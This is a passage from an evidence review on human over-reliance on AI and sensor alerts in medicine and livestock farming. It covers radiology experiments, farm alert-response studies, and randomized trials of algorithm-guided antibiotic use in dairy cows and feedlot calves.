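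Showing uncertainty may be of limited help, because people may pay more attention to the alert than to the number beside it. The Mars radiologists could see the model's confidence in every finding, and a red triangle appeared when it reached 60%. Those who saw the output at once marked 20% of findings as present when confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. The difference in confidence is too small to justify such a jump. In the group that decided before seeing the output, the share rose from 25% to 40%.

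Other displays may work better. Leroy and colleagues cite evidence that explicit uncertainty cues can help people match their trust to a tool's reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomized trial in which doctors see either two cues or neither. One cue gives the model's usual accuracy, and the other uses colour to show its confidence in each case. This design can test the cues' combined effect but not the effect of each one.

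### Deciding first, training and warnings

If people decide before they see the advice, it should not shape their first impression. Fogliato and colleagues review three earlier experiments on this with members of the public. Deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice in one experiment, slightly improved predictions in another and made no difference in the third.

Deciding first led the veterinary radiologists to ignore nearly all the advice. They changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, and 5% of those that disagreed with the model. They were a little more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong and a little less accurate when it was right. Because the model was usually right, deciding first did not improve their overall accuracy. It did not take measurably longer, but they found the model less useful than the other group did. When they saw a critical finding that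 the model had not flagged, they asked for a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group.

The Milan mammogram study also tested this remedy, with a different result. Radiologists who recorded their own reading first still changed a correct answer to match an altered rating in 33.9% of cases, almost the same as the 36.1% error rate when the rating came first. One possible reason for the difference is workload, since the Milan radiologists had one rating to reconsider, whereas those at Mars had 33 findings per image.

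Training people to use AI is popular, but there is limited evidence that it protects them from wrong advice. Doctors in both groups of the ChatGPT-4o trial had AI training, and it did not fully protect them. Without an untrained group, we can't tell whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Sánchez notes that training aimed only at cognitive biases has had inconsistent benefits. Knowledge of the task may protect people more. Experts in the first mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions better than novices, although the two groups differ in other ways too. If task knowledge made the difference, teaching a milker to recognise mastitis may help more than a lecture on the limits of AI.

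Some experimental evidence supports warning people about AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students classified pictures of tissue for an invented disease. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third was given no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but only the first draws attention to mistakes. Warning students about errors made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

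That task made a warning unusually easy to act on, because students could check the advice by seeing whether dark or light cells were more common in each picture. A farmer who knows that 20% of alerts are wrong still has to work out which ones, often before a cow shows any signs.

### Skill when the tool is switched off

People who use a detection tool may become worse at detecting things without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors using a detection tool found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without one. But in another study, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics began using it routinely.

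The second study compared results before and after the change, without randomization. Patients, workloads or staff may also have changed in that time, so the fall cannot confidently be attributed to lost skill. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. A fall of six percentage points is still large enough to justify a better study, because it would mean that doctors miss about a fifth of the cases they used to find.

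People can also learn a tool's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used a similar tissue-sorting task, with 60 pictures and a simulated AI that was right on 50. Its ten mistakes were all on one type of picture, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. People who had worked with the AI came to make the same error themselves. Similarly, a new milker who trains with a camera that detects only clots might come to regard watery milk as normal.

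*Perceptions of AI in veterinary medicine* reports a survey in Hong Kong in which 49 of 79 vets, students and academic staff were concerned about losing practical experience. This shows that they were worried, but it isn't evidence that anyone has lost skill. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) propose regular "AI-off" assessments in which trainee surgeons reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They argue for the idea but give no trial results.

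A farm could adapt the idea by having the stockperson check a random group of cows before opening the alert list. This would keep the stockperson in practice and provide the random checks recommended earlier for estimating how many cases a tool misses.

### From the reading room to the barn

The effects probably run in the same direction in livestock health, but they are much less likely to be the same size. Wrong advice reduced accuracy in several medical specialties and with several kinds of tool, and there is no apparent reason to expect vets or farmers to be exceptions. The difference between novices and experts is also likely to matter, because some tools are meant for staff with little veterinary training.

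Experimenters chose how often the advice was wrong. Both mammogram studies with planted mistakes made 30% of the suggestions wrong, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency decisions, set its simulated tool's accuracy at 75%. If the inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues always responded to right and wrong advice as they did there, their overall accuracy would be about 62% when 30% of the advice was wrong and 77% when 5% was. Their behaviour might also change with the error rate. People who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, so each mistake could do more harm.

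Most of the livestock alerts in the Bavarian robot study were false, and a farmer who checks such alerts soon learns to expect to find nothing wrong. Experiments in which most advice is correct are therefore a poor guide to how farmers treat alerts. They may be a better guide to how a vet treats a language model that is usually right about drugs but occasionally invents a dose.

The Nottingham experiment also used an artificial mix of cases, two-thirds of which were cancers, compared with about five in every 1,000 women in ordinary Swedish screening. Mastitis on a given day is much rarer than cancer was in the test set, so a stockperson has little reason to expect it in a cow without an alert. The omission effect could therefore be stronger in a herd, but nobody can work out by how much from the mammogram results.

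A stockperson can check an alert by examining the cow, which provides evidence independent of the robot's conductivity reading. A radiologist and an image model judge the same picture, and both can miss a faint lesion. A false alert should therefore be easier to catch than a false mark on a mammogram. However, a sick cow that triggers no alert will still be missed if nobody examines her.

More information does not entirely remove the risk of over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language-model support used written cases or structured tasks. It instead tested doctors in live simulated consultations, where they could keep asking questions, and still reports a sign of over-reliance.

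Farmers also see the same animals repeatedly, whereas the radiologists judged each case once. After a month of alerts, a farmer may know that one cow always has high conductivity. A single-session experiment cannot measure this kind of learning. Farmers notice false alerts more readily than missed cases, so experience with a herd should reduce commission errors more than omission errors. A vet who asks a language model about a rare disease may get hardly any useful feedback on whether its answer was right.

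Most of these experiments tested diagnosis, and treatment decisions are harder to score. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave 228 doctors imperfect advice on supporting the circulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without advice, their decisions varied widely and were often poor. In a livestock version, researchers would also need to record each farmer's costs and aims before counting a decision as wrong.

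## Observations and interviews on farms that use the tools

Field studies can record what farmers do with real alerts on days when they also have other work. They cannot isolate the effect of wrong advice as experiments can, because nobody deliberately gives farmers wrong advice on a working farm. In the largest of these studies, farmers usually didn't go to look at the cow after an alert, although they rarely disbelieved it.

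### A year of alerts on four Kentucky farms

Eckelkamp and Bewley (2020), in *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology*, followed 1,171 cows on four commercial farms from October 2015 to October 2016. Each cow wore a leg tag that measured steps and lying time, and a collar that measured eating time. Software compared each day's figures with the cow's ten-day average and raised an alert if her steps, lying time or eating time fell at least 30% below it. For example, a cow that normally ate for five hours a day would trigger an alert if she ate for three and a half hours or less.

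The farmers received a daily list of alerts and sorted them into three categories: believed and checked, believed but not checked, and doubted and not checked. There were 24,012 alerts over the year, or about 16 per farm per day. Farmers believed 55% of the alerts but checked the cow after only 21%, so they believed about a third of all alerts without checking the cow. They doubted 8% and left the rest unsorted. A later review, *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* by Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022), credits the 21% figure to Hogeveen and colleagues, but it comes from the Kentucky study.

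Believing an alert did not mean thinking that the cow was ill. An earlier conference abstract on the same study, by Eckelkamp and Bewley, *Producer perception of precision dairy monitoring technology health alerts*, explains that the farmers accepted that her behaviour had changed. They gave several reasons for not checking her. The change was too small to worry about, they had no time, the weather had turned, or hoof trimming or a vet's visit had disturbed the cows. The abstract's totals differ slightly from the final paper's, but it gives results for each farm:

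| | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the year | 6,626 | 6,028 | 5,628 | 6,745 |
| Believed, cow checked | 2% | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Believed, cow not checked | 42% | 45% | 32% | 17% |
| Doubted, cow not checked | 4% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Not sorted | 52% | 38% | 20% | 38% |

The final paper reports that the share of alerts checked ranged from 2% to 45%. Farms 1 and 4 had almost the same number of alerts, but Farm 4 recorded 28 times as many checks, so the number of alerts can't explain the difference. Something about the farms or the people must have mattered more, but it is hard to tell what from only four farms.

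Farmers were more likely to believe an alert and check the cow on days with 20 alerts or fewer. They also checked more often on weekdays, and when the cow had recently calved, was in early lactation, was eating less, was less active or had reduced several behaviours at once. Paying more attention to newly calved cows makes sense because they fall ill most often. Checking less at weekends is harder to justify, because cows are no less likely to be ill then.

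Cutting every list to 20 alerts might not make farmers check more cows. A farmer with time for five checks will check half of a list of ten and a fifth of a list of 25, even if his attitude to the alerts is the same. Long lists may also have come on days when heat or hoof trimming affected the whole herd and the farmer already knew the reason for the alerts.

The farmers ignored more alerts completely as the year went on. One explanation is alarm fatigue, in which people respond less as alarms accumulate. *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production* (Lee, Tedeschi and Seo, 2026) lists it among the barriers to using sensors on farms. The farmers may also have learned that the alerts were not very useful. *Precision dairy technology-generated health alert accuracy and disease prediction* (Eckelkamp and Bewley) reports that alerts on four Kentucky farms over the same 12 months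 caught between 13% and 48% of recorded disease, depending on the disease and the time window. A third possibility is that the farmers got tired of sorting the alerts, which they did for the researchers, and may still have looked at the cows whose alerts they left unsorted.

### Mastitis alerts on seven Dutch farms

The Kentucky figures do not show how many of the unchecked cows were ill. A smaller Dutch study gives an estimate for mastitis. Klaske Buma, then a veterinary student, did the research as an internship project, according to Hogeveen's blog post *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013). For three weeks, the study followed farmers on seven farms that used automatic milking systems (AMS), or milking robots.

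The farmers checked only 3% of the mastitis alerts, but they chose well, because 67% of the alerts they checked were for cows with clinical mastitis. By comparison, no more than about 31% of the alerts on any list in the Bavarian robot study were correct. The farmers still missed 74% of the clinical cases among cows with alerts.

A rough calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose there were 1,000 alerts and each sick cow caused exactly one. The farmers checked 30 and found 20 sick cows. Those 20 were 26% of all cases, so about 57 more were among the 970 unchecked alerts. About 8% of all alerts were right, compared with 67% of those the farmers carefully chose to check and about 6% of those they didn't. The true figure for unchecked alerts may have been higher, because a sick cow can cause several alerts.

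With the invented prices from the earlier treatment calculation, checking a cow with a 6% chance of mastitis pays if the check costs less than about €8. On a robot farm, somebody has to find the cow in the barn and separate her from the herd, which could easily cost more. Leaving her alone may therefore make financial sense for the farmer, even if it means a cow with a painful udder goes untreated.

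Dutch farmers have told researchers that they choose which cows to check by combining the details behind an alert with what they already know about the cow. *How farmers make 'sense' from sensor data* (de Jong, Hempenius and van der Kamp), written by three employees of the robot maker Lely, gives examples of what farmers consider: whether she is in heat, has been ill recently or calved too recently to be inseminated again, and whether they expect to cull her. Heat can be a harmless explanation for unusual readings, whereas a farmer who expects to cull a cow may believe that she is ill and still see no point in treating her.

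The study covered only seven farms over three weeks, so 3% should not be taken as typical of robot farms. But the Kentucky and Dutch results both show that farmers choose which alerts to follow up, so a tool's measured sensitivity is an upper limit on the share of sick cows they will find by using it.

### Herds before and after sensors

If farmers don't act on most alerts, any benefit to the herd may be hard to detect. *Effect of sensor systems for cow management on milk production* looked for a benefit in records from 414 Dutch dairy farms from 2003 to 2013. Of these, 152 had sensor systems, including 103 with milking robots. The researchers knew when each farm had invested, so they could compare the years before and after. They could also compare farms that had sensors with the 262 without them.

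After the investment, the average cell count in milk, a sign of udder infection, rose slightly on robot farms and fell slightly on farms with conventional milking and mastitis sensors. Milk production per cow rose on the robot farms and fell on the conventional ones.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of a sensor from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A milking robot changes how often cows are milked and who handles them. Nearly all of the conventional farms that bought sensors had also made another major change, such as a new barn or milking parlour, so a fall in production afterwards is weak evidence of the sensors' effect. Including farms without sensors helps to remove nationwide trends, but it doesn't make the two groups alike, since farmers who invest may already have been planning to expand or to work fewer hours.

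Quite a few Dutch farmers had sensors only because a new milking system included them, and these farmers made little use of them. An average across all sensor owners could therefore hide a benefit on the farms where somebody acts on the alerts.

When a farm replaces its milkers with a robot, cell counts are a better measure of the change in udder health than recorded cases of clinical mastitis, because they don't depend on whether anyone inspected the cow. Suppose recorded cases fall from 40 a year to 25 after the switch. Udder health may have improved, or 15 cases may have gone unnoticed because nobody was looking at the milk. The Dutch farmers' missed cases make the second explanation plausible.

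Evidence that sensors save labour is easier to find than evidence that they improve health. *Characterization of Dutch dairy farms using sensor systems for cow management* (2015) reports fewer labour hours per cow on farms with sensors, but no difference in milk production per cow. In a computer simulation by Pfrombeck (2025), which the sensor maker smaXtec hosts on its website, the return on a sensor system depended strongly on the assumptions about labour. Kleen and Guatteo (2023), in *Precision Livestock Farming*, found few studies showing a measurable effect of such technology on animal health or productivity. A health benefit is possible but unproven, and a convincing test would assign herds or cows to monitoring at random.

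### Does monitoring erode stockmanship?

Fewer hours per cow can mean less lifting and cleaning, or less time watching the animals. Critics worry about losing watching time, because stockmanship, the skill of reading animals by eye, takes practice. Werkheiser (2020), in *Technology and responsibility*, raises the moral question of whether a farmer can fulfil a duty of care through a monitoring system.

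He begins with the case in favour. Farms are getting bigger, and one person can't give individual attention to thousands of animals. If a farmer installs a system that can, the animals benefit because of the farmer's choice. On this view, the farmer has fulfilled the duty by delegating it.

Werkheiser doubts that this is enough. We don't usually think people can meet their responsibilities to a small child, an elderly relative or a pet by having a machine pay attention for them. He gives two reasons for applying the same standard to livestock. First, engineers may not know some of the signs that farmers look for, and people learn some of those signs only by getting to know a particular animal. He compares this with what a teacher knows about a pupil beyond standardized test results. Second, caring for a dependent animal may include a duty to have a relationship with it, which an automatic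 feeder doesn't provide.

Researchers can test the first reason by comparing what sensors and staff find. Accuracy figures can't settle the second, because even with a perfect sensor the farmer would have no relationship with the cow. Someone who thinks farmers only have a duty to keep animals healthy and comfortable will reject the second reason. Werkheiser concedes that farmers on very large units probably can't fulfil a duty to form such relationships anyway, and he doesn't think his concerns justify abandoning the technology. He objects that monitoring may let these farms present themselves as attentive to their animals when they aren't.

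The practical reply is that sensors monitor animals when nobody else would. Werkheiser quotes the UK's Farm Animal Welfare Committee as noting that a bolus can detect a digestive disorder before a stockperson could see it. Experimental support comes from a New York dairy, where 1,121 cattle wore collars that measured activity and rumination (chewing the cud). *Ruminate on this* (Stangaferro, Perez and Giordano, 2019) describes how software turned these readings into a health score from 0 to 100, with an alert below 86. Staff examined every cow daily for the first ten days after calving and could not see the scores.

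Staff diagnosed 104 metabolic and digestive disorders, and the score flagged 97 of them, on average about two days before the staff did. The cows were closely supervised, so the lead might be longer on farms where staff check them less often. For mastitis, the lead was only about half a day, and milk production had usually begun to fall two or three days before diagnosis. Stangaferro and colleagues suggest that inspecting the milk or tracking daily yields may work better for that disease. Only cows the staff diagnosed counted as ill, so the trial shows that collars can give an earlier warning, but not whether they find cows that staff would have missed.

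A small study of beef cattle suggests the opposite. *Using precision tools to manage and evaluate the effects of mineral and protein supplements in grazing heifers* also reviewed past alerts from CowManager ear tags on 60 heifers. The tags issued 146 alerts for 34 of the animals, but only three of those 34 needed treatment, all for foot rot, an infection that makes cattle lame. Staff found foot rot in another nine heifers that had triggered no alert. The numbers are too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but it makes sense that a collar would detect a cow's loss of appetite while a person would notice a limp.

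Tuyttens and colleagues are more concerned with how monitoring changes people, and they warn of both under-reliance and over-reliance. They cite the 21% figure from Kentucky as evidence of under-reliance, but it doesn't really fit, since the farmers there doubted only 8% of alerts. They mostly believed the sensor but did not think the change in behaviour was worth a trip to the barn.

Tuyttens and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of over-reliance on farms. Their one example is a report that 15% of dairy farmers relied only on sensors to decide when to inseminate a cow. That may be reasonable, because Tuyttens and colleagues also say that commercial heat sensors are at least as accurate as watching the cows. The experiments in the previous section give better reason for concern, although they took place in hospitals and laboratories.

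Tuyttens and colleagues also think economic pressure makes farmers more likely to respond to the hours saved by keeping more animals or employing fewer people than by spending more time with their animals. Machines also tend to take over neutral or pleasant contact, such as feeding and milking, and leave people to vaccinate and move the animals, which may then become more afraid of people. They also warn that staff who depend on alerts may, over the years, lose the ability to spot a sick animal themselves, which would matter most when the system failed.

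The Dutch survey supports only part of this prediction. Farms with sensors spent fewer labour hours per cow, but their herds had not grown faster than those on other farms. The survey also did not separate time spent watching cows from other work. None of these studies tested stockpeople's skills before and after a farm installed sensors, so the worry about lost skill is reasonable but lacks direct evidence.

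### What farmers and vets say

Interviews can show where people think their own observation falls short, though they can't establish whether a skill has declined. Van Veen, van den Oever and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of laying hen farmers, poultry veterinarians, and poultry experts*, interviewed 20 farmers, nine vets and 15 other specialists in western Europe and Canada. The farmers kept flocks of 3,000 to 99,000 laying hens in aviaries, which are barns with several tiers. Nobody can know each bird in a flock that large, so the argument about individual relationships is weaker here than for a dairy herd.

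Most of those interviewed judged a flock by its production, sound and behaviour. In a questionnaire, 29% of the farmers did not agree that they could detect sources of stress early by observation. The vets and specialists said that farmers may not notice gradual feather loss because they have no healthy standard to compare it with, and that they record temperature and humidity without using the figures. Most of those who mentioned climate judged it by how the air felt, even in barns with climate sensors, so adding another sensor would not solve the problem.

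The specialists and vets wanted a monitoring system to give farmers instructions after a warning, so that farmers would neither ignore the problem nor worry about it needlessly. Farmers put more emphasis on the warning itself. One said, "A warning system first, because you visit the house every day anyway." Nearly half of the specialists hoped the system would eventually adjust conditions in the barn automatically, which the farmers and vets did not have in mind.

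Doubts about whether the sensors would work well enough to justify their cost were the most common obstacle, raised by 80% of participants. All nine vets questioned whether the industry was ready, partly because they saw limits to how far sensors could replace human observers. Among the farmers, 30% raised the same issue. The vets may know more about what sensors miss, or they may be defending their own role, but the interviews don't show which. About a third of the farmers feared that the government or other organizations would misuse or misread their data.

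These were mostly opinions about future products. Only one of the 20 farmers had cameras watching the hens, so the study provides little evidence of how people behave after months of alerts. The researchers also favoured farmers interested in innovation when choosing participants, and at least one author was affiliated with Vencomatic Group, which sells poultry housing.

Dairy farmers have more experience with alerts. Some farmers interviewed for *What do complementary and alternative medicines mean to UK dairy farmers* used collar alerts as another way to observe their cows. In a producer survey included in Borchers and Bewley's slides, *Precision Dairy Technologies*, 36% complained that they got too much information without knowing what to do with it, and 30% said they had too little time for the technology. Only 18% complained that it was unreliable or inflexible. Bewley told FeedNavigator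 (2015) that even good monitoring "doesn't take the place of the human decision making process". He and Borchers called for more training in how to interpret the data.

### Designing alerts that farmers act on

The simplest improvement is to send fewer alerts. In Kentucky, drops in lying time alone caused 9,777 alerts, 41% of the total, and these were not among the kinds that farmers were more likely to check. Removing them would have cut the average list from about 16 alerts per farm per day to ten. Before removing them, a maker would need to find out whether they caught sick cows that the other alerts missed. Eckelkamp and Bewley recommend concentrating on behaviours that farmers already find useful, but farmers can favour an alert that is a poor sign of disease.

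Farmers can also shorten the list themselves by raising the alert thresholds. Penn State Extension, the university's advisory service, says that most commercial systems let farmers change these thresholds. It recommends adjusting them because some alerts for newly calved cows were designed using smaller European herds. However, a higher threshold misses more cases, as with the DeLaval robots in Bavaria.

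Ranking avoids some of this loss, because less likely cases stay on the list and farmers can check them when they have time. The Dutch farmers were already ranking alerts in their heads, using information on heat, recent illness and culling plans that a herd database often contains. Software could use heat and recent illness to estimate the chance of disease. It should keep culling plans separate, because they affect whether treatment pays but not whether the cow is ill. A ranked list could also show which alerts are new and which are weeks old, and put urgent cases at the top on Saturdays, when farmers are less inclined to look.

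An alert also needs to lead to an action. The New York health score flags cows that need attention but does not identify what is wrong with them. Stangaferro and colleagues point out that early alerts make this harder, because staff must choose a treatment before there are clear signs. A more useful message might prompt the stockperson to take the cow's temperature, inspect her milk and look again the next day. If staff could record the result in one tap, the maker could also see which alerts led to a diagnosis. These are reasonable inferences from how farmers behave, but the field studies here did not test whether redesigned alerts lead to healthier cows.

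Makers should also state how many alerts a farm of a given size can expect at a realistic rate of disease. A specificity of 97% means about nine false alerts a day in a herd of 300 cows and 36 in a herd of 1,200. Keeping false alerts to 20 a day requires a specificity of about 93% in the smaller herd and 98% in the larger one. The best figures from Kentucky were 48% sensitivity and 97% specificity, though not necessarily for the same disease or time window. If 1% of a 300-cow herd were sick on a given day, a tool that achieved both would raise about ten alerts, of which one or two would be correct, and it would miss one or two sick cows.

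## Trials in which a tool chose which animals got antibiotics

A randomized trial can isolate a tool's effect, unlike before-and-after records from farms that bought sensors. Researchers randomly assign animals to treatment guided by the tool or to usual practice, then measure health and drug use in both groups. The guided group should have more illness if the tool misses sick animals, and the tool will save little medicine if it selects too many healthy ones.

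Comparisons without random assignment can be misleading. In *Selective Dry-Off Therapy in Conventional Dairy Farms*, a 2025 study of 74 cows on two Czech farms, udder quarters that got antibiotics tended to have more mastitis afterwards than quarters that didn't. The antibiotics probably didn't cause the difference, because the treated quarters were more likely to have been infected before treatment.

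### Choosing cows when milking stops

Farmers don't milk a dairy cow during her dry period, the six or seven weeks before she calves. In blanket dry-cow therapy, every cow gets a long-acting antibiotic in all four quarters of the udder at the last milking. About 80% of US herds do this, according to *Selective dry cow therapy on US dairy farms*, although about 80% of quarters have no infection at that point. Selective therapy limits the antibiotic to cows or quarters that probably need it.

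Rowe, Godden and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized controlled non-inferiority trial investigating the effect of 2 selective dry-cow therapy*, compared two ways of choosing them. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 cows in seven US herds to three groups:

1. In the blanket group, every quarter got the antibiotic.
2. In the culture group, staff took milk from each quarter and incubated it on a plate for 30 to 40 hours. Only quarters whose milk grew bacteria got the antibiotic.
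3. In the algorithm group, a cow got the antibiotic in all four quarters if any test in that lactation had shown more than 200,000 cells per millilitre, or if she had had at least two cases of clinical mastitis. Otherwise she got none.

Every cow also got an internal sealant, which plugs the teat against new infections.

Both selective methods cut antibiotic use at drying-off by 55%. After calving, 23% of all quarters were infected, with little difference between the groups. Both methods passed a non-inferiority test for the cure of existing infections, meaning that the results ruled out a drop in the cure rate larger than a set limit.

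The companion paper, *Randomized controlled trial investigating the effect of 2 selective dry-cow therapy protocols*, followed the cows for 120 days after calving. Milk yield and the risk of death or culling were similar in all three groups. The rate of clinical mastitis in the algorithm group was 0.83 times the blanket group's (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.09), and the rate in the culture group was 0.82 times the blanket group's (0.58 to 1.15). A rise in clinical mastitis of more than 9% with the algorithm, or 15% with culture, is therefore unlikely.

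Those limits apply to whole groups, but only some cows in the algorithm group went without antibiotics. If those cows would normally have had half of the group's mastitis, a 9% rise across the group could mean an 18% rise among them. Still, most decision-support tools have weaker evidence of safety. The US Department of Agriculture funded the trial, and the drug company Zoetis donated the antibiotic and sealant.

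The algorithm needs only records that many farms already keep, yet it did as well as laboratory culture of every quarter. In the research group's simulation of 50,000 herds, described in AgProud's *Selective dry cow therapy* (2021), the algorithm saved an average of $7.83 per cow compared with blanket treatment, while culture saved $2.14. One in four simulated herds lost money with culture, but none did with the algorithm. These figures assume no extra mastitis. With 45% of quarters treated, as in the trial, the average farm would still save money with the algorithm if mastitis rose by 1%, but not if it rose by 2%.

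Other trials found similar results but are less precise. The meta-analysis *Effects of Selective Dry Cow Treatment on Intramammary Infection Risk after Calving* lists two in which the risk of infection was 1.04 and 1.07 times as high with selective treatment. The smaller one had fewer than 200 udder quarters and could not rule out a 50% increase in risk.

### When farmers apply the rule themselves

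In some trials, trained technicians sample the cows and give the treatments. Lipkens, Piepers and De Vliegher (2023), in *Impact of Selective Dry Cow Therapy on Antimicrobial Consumption, Udder Health*, left the treatments to farmers in 12 Belgian herds. Cows with odd ear-tag numbers got blanket treatment. For cows with even numbers, the farmer followed a rule:

1. Give antibiotics if the cow has had clinical mastitis since her last milk test, or if any of her last three test results is missing.
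2. Otherwise, compare the three cell counts with limits that depend on whether she has calved more than once and on the cell count of the herd's bulk milk.
3. If the counts indicate no infection with the more harmful bacteria, give only a sealant.

Of the 222 cows under this rule, 75 (34%) got no antibiotics at drying-off, but the share ranged from 6% to 74% across herds. The researchers also counted antibiotic courses for udder disease up to 100 days after calving.

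| Antibiotic courses per cow | Blanket | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| At drying-off | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| For mastitis afterwards | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Total | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Extra mastitis treatments offset more than two-fifths of the initial reduction in antibiotic use. The overall reduction was 15% per cow. The paper reports 22% because it compares the groups' total courses, and the selective group had fewer cows.

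Clinical mastitis affected 18.9% of the selective group and 16.4% of the blanket group, and farmers culled 8.6% and 5.3% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial increase in either outcome in the selective group. A rough 95% confidence interval that ignores differences between herds runs from about 4 percentage points less mastitis in the selective group to 9 points more. For culling, it runs from about 1 point less to 8 points more.

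Withholding antibiotics does not seem to explain these differences, though. Only 11 of the 42 mastitis cases and one of the 19 culls in the selective group involved cows that had not received antibiotics. Lipkens and colleagues suggest that farmers, who knew each cow's group, watched those in the selective group more closely.

The farmers gave 149 antibiotic courses at drying-off, two more than the rule called for. However, the analysis includes only cows dried off according to the protocol, so it may have left out cows whose farmers overrode the rule. The farmers had also volunteered for the trial, and their herds had good udder health.

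A 2014 field study of 97 herds by Scherpenzeel and colleagues, which Lipkens and colleagues discuss, had a less favourable result, with untreated quarters doing significantly worse than treated quarters of the same cows. That study used no teat sealant and chose cows differently, so a farm that follows the newer rules but leaves out the sealant can't count on getting the newer results.

Treating single quarters uses less antibiotic than treating whole cows, but it can leave more infections. *Comparing antibiotic treatment at dry-off on one quarter versus all quarters* cites a calculation in which treating whole cows took 696 tubes and eliminated 109 infections, while treating single quarters took 275 tubes and eliminated 66. Each of the 43 additional cures therefore took about ten more tubes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the values used to set the treatment threshold.

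### Scoring cattle on arrival at the feedlot

Young beef cattle often arrive at a feedlot after a long journey from an auction market, and many soon develop bovine respiratory disease, an illness of the lungs and airways also known as shipping fever. Feedlots often respond with metaphylaxis, which means injecting every animal in a high-risk group with an antibiotic before most show signs of illness. On average, about five calves must get the injection to prevent one case, according to research cited by Nickell, Hutcheson and colleagues (2021) in *Comparison of a traditional bovine respiratory disease control regimen*.

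Their trial tested Whisper On Arrival, a machine-learned score meant to find the calves that need the injection. A handler holds a sensor against the calf's chest for eight seconds to record its heart and lungs, then enters the calf's temperature and weight. The software estimates the calf's chance of developing the disease and displays "Treat" if the estimate is above a threshold or "Do Not Treat" if it is below. The developers had built the score from data on earlier cattle that received no preventive antibiotics.

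The researchers randomly assigned 5,120 steers at four US sites to groups in which every calf got a saline injection, every calf got the antibiotic tildipirosin, or only the calves that Whisper selected got the antibiotic. Two groups used Whisper, one with a cautious threshold and one with a threshold that selected fewer calves. The table shows the share of calves that staff treated for respiratory disease in the first 50 or 60 days. The figures in brackets are the shares that got the antibiotic on arrival.

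| Site (calves per group) | Saline | All treated | Whisper, cautious | Whisper, sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 1 (490) | 18.9% | 5.9% | 7.6% (89%) | 9.2% (73%) |
| Texas 2 (200) | 27.7% | 15.9% | 13.4% (82%) | 16.4% (70%) |
| Oklahoma (490) | 17.5% | 8.6% | 10.3% (87%) | 10.2% (63%) |
| Nebraska (100) | 34.6% | 36.8% | 44.5% (82%) | 44.5% (57%) |

Nickell and colleagues report that Whisper cut preventive antibiotic use by 11% to 43% without harming health. The 43% reduction was at the smallest site, in Nebraska, where the antibiotic did not reduce illness even when every calf got it. Results from that site therefore can't show that Whisper preserves the benefit of treatment. Across all four sites, the average reduction was about 13% when the threshold was set to treat more calves and 33% when it was set to treat fewer.

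Within each site, illness did not differ significantly between the Whisper groups and the group in which every calf got the antibiotic. But the researchers did not set a limit in advance on how much extra illness would be acceptable, so this was not a non-inferiority test. At the first Texas site, illness was 3.3 percentage points higher with the sparing threshold than with full treatment, a difference that might matter to a feedlot.

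Too few calves died to compare death rates between the groups. The published percentages imply about 11 deaths from respiratory disease in the saline groups, 10 with full treatment, 7 with the cautious threshold and 13 with the sparing one, out of 1,280 calves in each case. At the two sites that followed calves until slaughter, about 11 died with the sparing threshold and 3 with full treatment. At the other two sites, about 2 died with the sparing threshold and 7 with full treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 calves per group, and more if calves in the same pen tend to fall ill together.

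Merck Animal Health and four research sites ran the trial, and two of the four authors worked for Merck or its subsidiary Allflex. Merck also makes the tildipirosin product that the trial used. Because Merck had an interest in both the score and the drug, it had more reason to test whether the two work together than whether a cheaper rule would do as well.

### Did the score pick the right calves?

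A useful score should preserve more of the antibiotic's benefit than treating the same share of calves at random. At the three sites where the antibiotic worked, the sparing threshold kept about 81% of the reduction in illness while treating 68% of the calves, and the cautious threshold kept about 91% while treating 87%. If each injection protected only the calf that got it, random selection should keep 68% and 87%. The score may have done somewhat better than that, but the margins are small and the data are noisy. At the first Texas site, the sparing threshold kept 75% of the benefit with 73% of the drug.

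*Random Metaphylaxis Effects on Health Outcomes and Growth Performance* (Hicks, 2023) describes an experiment at Texas Tech University that tested random selection. Researchers gave tildipirosin to none, a third, two-thirds or all of the steers in each pen. Over 35 days, 57.1% of steers needed treatment for respiratory disease in pens where none had received the drug, 54.5% where a third had, 27.9% where two-thirds had and 29.5% where all had. Treating a random two-thirds of the steers therefore appeared to work as well as treating them all.

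That result is uncertain because the trial had only 216 steers. The true illness rate could be about 16 percentage points higher in the group with two-thirds treated than in the fully treated group. Including deaths after the study ended, the two-thirds group lost about six of 53 steers, while the fully treated group lost one of 53. Chance may explain the difference, since the group with one-third treated also lost only one, but USDA ARS's *Innovation in Cattle Health* overstates the evidence when it says that partial treatment "maintains cattle health". It also puts the reduction in illness at 61%, whereas the figures above imply about 49%.

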